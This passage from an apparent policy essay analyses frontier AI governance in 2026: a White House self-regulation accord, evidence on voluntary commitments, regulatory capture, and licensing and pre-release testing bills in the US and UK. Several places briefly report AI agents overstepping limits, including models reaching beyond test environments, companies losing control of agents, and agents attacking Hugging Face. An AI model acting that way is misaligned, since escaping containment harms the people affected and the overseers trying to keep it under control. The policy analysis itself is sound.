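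Anthropic could reflect that difference in an honest promise to pause for up to three months on its own if its safeguards fell behind, and for longer if named rivals also paused. Outsiders could check such a promise, and the company could realistically keep it. Honesty therefore explains why Anthropic might drop an open-ended pledge, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't replace it with a more limited one.

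The original pledge is no longer in Anthropic's policy, but it also still has influence because frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for binding rules, according to GovAI. Under the European code, which Anthropic signed, a company may not proceed with a model if the company judges its risk unacceptable. The company cannot remove this condition by revising its own policy. It would have to withdraw from the code, and the AI Act would still apply.

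Much of the restraint in 2026 went beyond what any written commitment required. Supporters of safety culture can fairly cite this, because a company that did only what its documents required would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra. However, OpenAI's two training pauses followed incidents that had drawn, or were about to draw, public attention. California alleges that the company publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. Restraint after a scandal is weaker evidence of good habits than restraint without public scrutiny, so Anthropic's delay, which Amodei says did not follow an incident at Anthropic, seems to be better evidence than OpenAI's pauses.

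Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection holds even if every decision so far has been right. Jain's team found the problem and OpenAI's leaders acted on it, but the leaders could have kept the October date despite the results, and the public might never have learned of the problem.

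Amodei seems to accept much of this. His November essay pairs the delay with principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses these principles one by one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and complains that Amodei also asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Even if Amodei is right, the evaluators would be useful because they could see a result like GPT-6.1 Astra's before the company decided what to do about it. But they could not stop a launch unless the law gave someone the power to act on what they found.

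## The 2026 White House accord and the industry case for self-regulation

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page of text followed by a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

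Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
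2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the wording about break-ins came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

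Suppose a safety team gets odd test results a week before a launch. If the four layers work, the results reach the internal team and then the board committee, which OpenAI's staff could not count on in 2024. But the accord does not require the company to delay the launch. Companies promise to resolve issues promptly, which could mean after release, and each company decides what counts as an issue. The outside auditor examines whether the controls work in general and may not arrive until months later. At Meta, the board committee would also answer to a board that Zuckerberg can replace, because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

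The accord uses "should", which is weaker than "must", but ends with a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. It sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding". A broken promise could still have legal consequences, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. But Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the commission.

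### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord originally had no dates. In October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that it would include the vice president and the treasury secretary. On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on the deadlines below, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

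| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a launch |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls | How long the timetable may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
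| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. They also show that the government intends to follow up. But they are as voluntary as the accord itself, and for the last one, the companies only "will aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

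### What supporters and critics made of it

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He also said the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Basu reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg were more cautious, calling the accord a start.

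The libertarian Cato Institute gave the accord qualified support. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, rejected the whole approach. He said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had already taken this view in May, five months before the White House asked the companies to regulate themselves. The White House was then reportedly considering government oversight of tests before release. Hardin (2026),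 in *White House working group on AI*, quotes Anthony Aguirre of the institute calling that plan a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate".

Professional auditors made a narrower criticism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the greatest risks from the audit and publicise a favourable report. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) called for rules for the profession too, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both critics work in auditing and could profit from stricter standards, and Desai's firm sells AI assessments. But the gaps are easy to confirm from the accord, and Krawiec's research on cosmetic compliance suggests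 that companies would use the freedom these gaps give them.

### The case for leaving safety to the companies

The industry's argument combines three claims, and each has some evidence behind it.

The first argument for self-regulation is that responsible companies already take the precautions that matter. They have the models, the computing power and most of the experts, and an accident would lose them customers and expose them to lawsuits. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI shelved a finished model and Anthropic delayed its next training run, both without an order from a regulator. A law requiring such restraint might therefore add paperwork without changing anyone's behaviour.

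An earlier set of promises offers a partial test of this claim. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models internally and externally before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what models can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. The average score was 53 percent. The first group averaged about 69 percent and the second about 45, while Apple scored far below both. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent.

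The average score for the security of model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero could still have had excellent security and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, but the public had no way to tell which companies had kept the promise. The difference between the groups is also hard to interpret, because the first consisted mostly of large developers of general-purpose models, while the second included companies such as Adobe and Palantir, for which some of the commitments were less suitable.

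The scores thus support a weaker version of the claim, that some leading companies do a good deal of what they promise. But a good score guarantees little, since OpenAI came first in 2025 and its agents attacked Hugging Face a year later. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before that attack. A rule would still be useful for other companies even if the best ones did not need it.

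The second claim is that outside rules would replace judgement with box-ticking. An experienced safety team can notice strange model behaviour that no existing test measures. If the law prescribes twelve tests, managers will ask whether the model passed them, and the team may gradually stop looking for anything else. Trump made a related point when he told reporters that it would be very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex.

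This is a good objection to detailed prescriptive rules, and Schuett and colleagues accept much of it. It is much weaker against a duty of care or liability, because neither gives a company a list to tick off. It also applies to self-regulation, since an auditor the company hires to confirm that "controls are operating as intended" can tick boxes as mechanically as a government inspector, and has more reason to please the company. By signing the accord, the companies also conceded that outsiders can usefully assess their controls.

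The third claim is that rules would be premature because they could soon be out of date, a risk Schuett and colleagues warned about. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave an example when he told reporters that the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. If Congress had enacted them at once, companies might now be following obsolete rules.

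However, the claim contains no date or condition at which it would stop being true. The technology will probably still be changing quickly in 2030, so a company could make the same argument then. The argument would be more persuasive if its supporters named what was missing, such as a reliable test for deception, and agreed to support a rule once it existed. The danger of acting too early also depends on the rule. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, is unlikely to become obsolete soon.

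### Good practice as an argument against particular laws

Companies oppose laws for many reasons, most of them unrelated to safety culture. Testing whether talk of good practice helps them avoid regulation requires finding cases where a company cited its own practice as a reason not to pass a specific rule.

The clearest example comes from the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In 2022 European legislators were considering rules that could have classed general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with heavy obligations. OpenAI sent officials a white paper, which TIME obtained and described in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). The company outlined its safeguards against misuse and called its approach to reducing those risks "industry-leading", but said it was concerned that the proposed wording would still capture all its general-purpose systems by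 default. An analyst at the digital rights group Access Now took this to mean "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that the company boasted about its safety measures but objected to making them a legal minimum.

In the same paper, OpenAI made a separate argument that did not depend on trusting the company. It said that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high risk in itself but could be put to high-risk uses, so the law should focus on those uses.

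In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. European developers, notably Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules for such models, but the three governments were mainly worried that Europe would fall behind in AI. The proposal failed, and the final Act included binding duties for these models.

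The record is more mixed on SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that would have imposed a duty of care. In August 2024, OpenAI argued in a letter to Senator Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should set the rules. These arguments concern competition and jurisdiction, and their strength doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had any safety practices. Anthropic came closer to defending self-regulation. In a letter that July, it proposed that companies design their own safety plans and face liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It argued that a regulator enforcing standards before any harm occurred might easily choose the wrong ones. After the legislature made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

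Wiener used the companies' promises to argue for his bill. In reply to OpenAI, he said the bill only required large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already committed to doing. If the companies were keeping their promises, compliance would require little more of them.

A year later, OpenAI did propose that a voluntary step should count in place of a legal duty. In its letter to Governor Newsom, it suggested that California treat developers as complying with state AI rules if they had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Avoiding duplicate work is a reasonable aim, and the European code is demanding. But a company negotiates its own federal agreement, and could end up with much weaker terms than the state would have set.

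These cases confirm that companies sometimes use their good practice as an argument against binding rules, but rarely as their main argument. Their objections about cost, competition and jurisdiction probably influenced legislators more, and critics who treat every industry objection as an appeal to culture would miss them.

### Do voluntary measures displace law?

A voluntary measure could also prevent a law without anyone making the argument, because people feel that somebody has dealt with the problem. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested this idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using survey experiments on environmental policy with three groups that can press for regulation: voters, activists and government officials. The researchers varied what participants learned about companies' voluntary efforts to limit environmental damage, then measured how much the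 participants wanted stricter government rules.

Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced the demand for strict regulation in all three groups. The result is most striking for activists and officials, because one might expect them to recognise a token gesture. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

The experiments are good evidence that displacement can happen, because they isolated the effect of the voluntary programme from other influences on opinion, but they are weaker evidence of how often it happens. Participants answered questions about policy, whereas a real law also depends on lobbying, elections and the legislature's timetable. Pollution is also more familiar than frontier AI, and people may be harder to reassure about a technology they fear. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken nine to twelve days before the accord, 73 percent of respondents worried that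 AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but that neither company signed. If the experimental finding about participation is a good guide, a pact joined by all the leading companies would have reduced pressure for a law more. This creates an awkward choice for anyone who wants both a voluntary scheme and a law, because wider participation makes the scheme work better but also makes it more likely to displace a law.

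Displacement is not always bad. Suppose a good law would remove 60 percent of the risk of a catastrophe and a voluntary pact would remove 20 percent. Without the pact, the law would have a 40 percent chance of passing, and if it passed, it would replace the pact. Whether displacement is bad depends on numbers like these, which are invented for illustration.

| Effect of the pact | Chance of the law | Expected reduction in risk |
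|---|---|---|
| No pact | 40% | 0.4 × 60 = 24% |
| Useful pact, little displacement | 30% | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32% |
| Useful pact, heavy displacement | 10% | 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24% |
| Cosmetic pact that removes 5% of the risk, little displacement | 30% | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5 = 21.5% |

A useful pact can make people safer even if it makes a law somewhat less likely, but a cosmetic one does harm if it lowers the chance of a law at all. The accord's value therefore depends largely on whether its four layers change what companies do, which is why the missing standards for auditors matter.

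There is some circumstantial evidence that the accord displaced federal legislation. According to Stan's report on the drafting, the idea for the accord came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Speaker Johnson at a state dinner. Johnson, who has much influence over which bills the House considers, then stood with the company heads when they presented it. Opponents blocked a Senate bill on frontier AI the same day. But Trump already opposed federal legislation and Congress was already at an impasse, so the accord may have had little to displace.

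California and the European Commission continued their inquiries after the accord, and California sued OpenAI in November. The accord has not protected its signatories from officials who already had legal powers. If it displaces anything, it will probably be future federal legislation.

### Who wrote the accord, and the question of capture

Politico's sources described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. He discussed its principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support. Two sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

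This raises the question of regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators towards the interests of the industry they govern. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly that it would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. They most often named the following channels of influence:

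- agenda-setting, or deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss (15 of 17 interviews)
- advocacy, including lobbying (13)
- academic capture, where researchers depend on the industry (10)
- control over information (9)
- cultural capture through status, where officials defer to people they admire (7)
- influence over the media (7).

"Cultural capture" is a separate concept from safety culture, but the two could interact, because an official who admires a company's founders may accept the company's account of its own safety habits without checking it.

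The interviews show what informed people worry about, not how much influence companies have. The sample of seventeen is small, and experts who expect capture may be too quick to see it. Still, the accord closely fits the channel of influence they named most often. Zuckerberg supplied a draft based on internal controls and company-hired auditors, and the other guests discussed that plan instead of a licence or a compulsory test. Advocacy also played a part in the wider relationship. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. This does not show that the money bought the accord, which also fits Trump's long-standing dislike of regulation.

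Companies can properly draft a promise that applies only to themselves, so it would also be premature to call the accord itself regulatory capture. The accord would become a problem if Congress later copied it into law without asking whether it was strict enough, or cited it as a reason to pass no law.

### Voluntary standards that became law

Defenders of voluntary measures can point out that such measures often come before binding ones, as the companies' safety frameworks did. Legislators found it easier to require a document that several companies had already written than to invent one. The companies' voluntary practice had also made it harder to argue that such rules were impossible to follow.

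The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments said they intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Within months, a voluntary promise became a legal duty when President Biden issued an executive order that October requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. That duty ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after winning the election, and the companies' promises had no legal force to replace it.

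The accord is less firm about regulation than the 2023 promises, which the companies treated as a bridge to it. It ends by saying only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. That sentence could still help a legislator who wants to make outside audits compulsory, and who can now quote six company heads on the importance of such audits.

People who want better safety culture often want regulation as well, so it is hard to treat them as a single lobby for weak rules. The nuclear experts who defined safety culture thought that it rested on legislation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and several company heads have offered their own plans for regulation. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. A company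 that only wanted to avoid federal rules would have little reason to draft some, but it might do so if it thought rules were coming and wanted to influence them. General support for regulation therefore does not settle whether a company wants weak rules.

### Telling sincere appeals from strategic ones

A company's response to a bill that would require what it already does is better evidence of its sincerity than its general statements. If it believes in its own practices, it should be fairly comfortable with such a law, because careless rivals would have to bear the same costs. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 counts against it on this test, and Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 counts in its favour. The test is imperfect, since a sincere company might fear a badly drafted law or a large number of lawsuits. But it could name the clause it objects to and say what wording it would accept, as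 Anthropic did with SB 1047.

A company's private statements to officials should also match its public ones. OpenAI's white paper on the AI Act attracted attention partly because it came to light while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. If governments published every written submission on AI bills within a month, outsiders could routinely compare the two without waiting for a journalist to obtain the documents.

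Safety teams and outside audits that appear when a bill is close to passing and shrink after it fails are probably part of a political strategy. A practice that continues when nobody is threatening to regulate is more likely to be a habit. Researchers could look for these patterns by comparing safety budgets, staff numbers and the length of testing before and after important votes, although companies publish few of these figures.

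An engineer may sincerely believe in her employer's safety culture while a lobbyist at the same company uses her work to argue against a law. For the public, these motives matter less than whether the company accepts checks it cannot control. The accord will soon provide some evidence of this, because each company must choose an auditor by 31 December and can decide how much freedom to give it. Letting the auditor set the scope and publish an unfavourable report would be a significant concession, but a company could also meet the deadline by hiring a firm that helped design its controls and releasing only a favourable summary.

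## Licensing and compulsory testing before release

Under the White House accord, a company may release a model even if its own auditor has doubts about it, whereas a company that needs a licence must first persuade someone outside the company.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme of this kind, which it calls approval regulation. The scheme borrows mainly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would cover any model that a developer plans to train with computing power above a very high threshold.

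### What the developer must prove, and when

The developer needs its first approval before training begins. It applies for a training authorisation and gives the regulator details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how the model's capabilities will grow. The regulator also verifies the safety and security measures that it and the developer have agreed. Since there is no model to test yet, the regulator mostly examines the company, for instance whether it can protect the model's weights from theft.

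The regulator monitors training. During this period, it lists the requirements the model must meet for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one. The experiments take place after training ends, and the regulator checks the results against the list. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that sets the conditions for legal use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

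The developer bears the burden of proof throughout. The regulator does not have to show that the model is dangerous, so an odd, unexplained test result counts against the developer if it concerns something on the list.

Anderljung and colleagues were more tentative in 2023. They offered licensing as one option for release and "potentially" for development too, but their account of the risks helps explain why a government might want checks at both stages. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a company may have a dangerous model in its data centre before anyone thinks to test for the danger. That is a reason to check the company's security before training. Models can also spread quickly once released, which is a reason to check them beforehand. A regulator could also allow release with extra safeguards rather than simply approve or refuse it. Anderljung and colleagues also warned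 against overregulation and conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

### The comparison with drugs

In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse one. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials to test whether drugs work.

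Two details of this history matter for AI. If a regulator has a deadline for refusing a product, missing the deadline approves the product by default. Massengill tested its drug before release, so a law that required only "testing" would not have saved anyone.

Licensing AI models differs from licensing drugs, mostly in ways that make the AI regulator's job harder. Researchers can observe a drug's harms directly in a trial, but they cannot stage an AI catastrophe, so they have to measure what a model can do and infer the danger from that. A drug has a fixed formula, whereas developers update their models and customers connect them to new tools, so the product in use can soon differ from the one that was certified. Patients who take a risky drug also stand to benefit from it, while an AI catastrophe could kill people who never used the model.

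Drugs are easier to recall than published AI models, which strengthens the case for requiring approval before an AI model is released. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and retrieved the remaining 234 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide. Inspectors can't retrieve a model's weights once a developer has published them.

*Certified Safe* is also right that an AI regulator would have relatively few products to examine, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. The regulator could spend far more time on each than the FDA can on each drug.

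### From the 2023 hearings to a voluntary review

In 2023 licensing had support from both industry and Congress. *Certified Safe* lists as supporters Sam Altman of OpenAI, who backed licensing in answers to the Senate, and Senators Richard Blumenthal (a Democrat) and Josh Hawley (a Republican), who published a joint framework for an AI law that September.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, was narrower than a full licence. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer complied with the rules of a federal evaluation programme, with a penalty of $1 million a day. Developers would have to take part in the tests but not pass them, so a company could comply fully even if its results were worrying.

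President Trump chose a voluntary approach. In the opening of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), he refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework and a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. These agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

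Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the order would have given the government 90 days with certain models before release, and that the final version cut this to 30. The order also expressly rejects compulsory licensing.

The government has a good reason to classify the threshold: a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and would let developers train their models to score just below the line. But secrecy makes it hard for developers to plan, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated two companies alike. On 4 August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained in a letter that the oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The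 threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens might never reach it.

The order remains in force. The framework that the White House reviewed with developers in August is still optional and unpublished.

### Compulsory access: Warner's two bills

Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would make it a legal duty to give the government access to the most advanced models 45 days before release. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). His objection is little evidence of how many senators support the bill, and Warner has promised to keep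 pursuing it.

He had introduced a separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, in July. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* says the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Developers would have to hand over the model's weights and would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day they sold the model without complying, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The minimum fine would not deter a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, which takes in $100,000 in under three minutes.

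The July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. This definition would include a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss, but a developer would need to know what its model can do before it could tell whether the law applied.

Access before release gives government experts time to find a problem, but it is weaker than a licence because they have no power to delay the launch if they find one.

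### A power to block: the Senate draft

Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would go further. Rozen (2026) outlined the bill in September, citing unnamed sources, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

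The draft might also let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A company would then have to defend its methods when asked, but it would not need permission for each launch. The outline does not specify what the government would have to show a judge to keep a model off the market. A safety team's unexplained results would rarely be enough if the government had to prove that a catastrophe was likely. But if it only had to show that the company could not explain those results, the power would work almost like a licence.

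Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing. The choice matters because a government that sees only the developer's own results can make little use of a power to block models.

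The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and January (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

### Licensed examiners: the House bill

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's frontier AI provisions.

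The FRONTIER Act would require licences for examiners but not for models. According to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. This would apply to companies that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier could inspect unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

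The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. If the company demanded a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. The fine for disobeying it could be $10 million per violation per day, a serious sum even for a company that earns $55 million a day.

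This is close to the opposite of the scheme in *Certified Safe*, because the company may launch unless the government proves that a catastrophe is imminent, which is a demanding standard. A verifier with access to the records might well find the safety team's odd results a week before a launch. But if those results would take another month to explain, they probably would not meet that standard, so the launch would go ahead.

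The bill would also need a capable regulator. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, points out that only a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the office that would implement it. The office's head would have 180 days to write the rules on safety frameworks and licensing the verifiers.

| Proposal | Who must prove what | Position in early December 2026 |
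|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* scheme | The developer proves that the model meets each requirement | A proposal only |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; companies choose whether to take part | In force |
| Warner's 45-day bill | The developer gives access | Blocked on 29 September |
| Warner's 21-day bill | The developer gives access and hands over the weights | Introduced in July |
| Senate draft | The developer may have to show reasonable steps; the test for blocking a model is unsettled | Talks stalled in September |
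| FRONTIER Act | The government justifies any order to stop | Introduced on 23 July |

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith thinks the election could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Klobuchar and Cantwell will be in a stronger position to argue for government testing. But Trump opposed federal legislation in September, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

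### What would happen to state laws

The Senate draft and the House bill would both override state laws. Rozen reported that the Senate draft would stop states from enforcing their own rules on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit new state obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting that concern catastrophic risk from frontier models. Trahan's office says the bill targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law that requires audits.

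Developers can fairly complain about having to satisfy three similar laws with different deadlines. The House bill is also tougher than SB 53 in some respects. It would require an annual audit, which California dropped, and its ordinary fine is up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored the law for a month could owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million in California for the same violation. State attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal rules.

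States could not step in if the federal regulator failed to act. If the Commerce Department never hired enough staff to read the reports, for example, Illinois could not require its own audits. The June draft limited this danger by having the override expire after three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, but the summary of the July bill mentions no expiry date. Congress could also delay the override until the federal office had issued its rules and licensed its first verifiers.

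California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive the House bill, because the bill leaves in place the kind of general laws the state relies on.

### Britain's refusal

Britain has a highly regarded body for testing frontier models, the AI Security Institute, but no law that compels developers to submit to it. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to make independent testing before release a legal duty. His main reason, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, was that Britain might lose access to the frontier models if it passed a law. Reynolds added that no single country could pass such a law, and that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new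 regulator were created.

Reynolds has a point that Britain's bargaining power is limited, since most leading developers are American or Chinese and a company might skip a medium-sized market to avoid handing over an unreleased model. But when the European Union imposed binding duties, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed its code. They may not accept a British law, because Britain is a smaller market, but their response to the EU suggests that Reynolds should have to show why they would leave. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

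The argument about the institute's access is more troubling. If developers would withdraw access as soon as the state could act on the testers' findings, the institute can keep its access only while it has no power. Byrne chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), observes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Its list of ten gaps in British policy includes the lack of legal powers to gain access to models and to halt their release.

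A narrower law might reduce the risk that Reynolds describes. Parliament could require developers to give the institute the access they already give voluntarily, which would add little burden for a cooperative company. It could wait to create a power to block releases until the United States or the EU had a similar one.

### Can a regulator set a pass mark?

Licensing requires a standard for deciding what to approve. *Certified Safe* divides this into two problems, writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test each one, and recommends urgent work on both. According to the paper, evaluation techniques must improve before licensing can be effective.

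Part of the problem is political, because no experiment can determine how much risk the public should accept. The Commons committee argues that the government must make this decision. The FRONTIER Act tries to set a standard by calling mitigation acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read as simple arithmetic, this standard could be very permissive. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. Many people would refuse that bargain, particularly if the benefits went mostly to others.

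The technical problem is that a test can be wrong. The table uses invented figures for 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and a test that wrongly fails one in ten safe models.

| Test | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back | Dangerous share of those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 80% of dangerous models | 2 | 9 | 2.4% |
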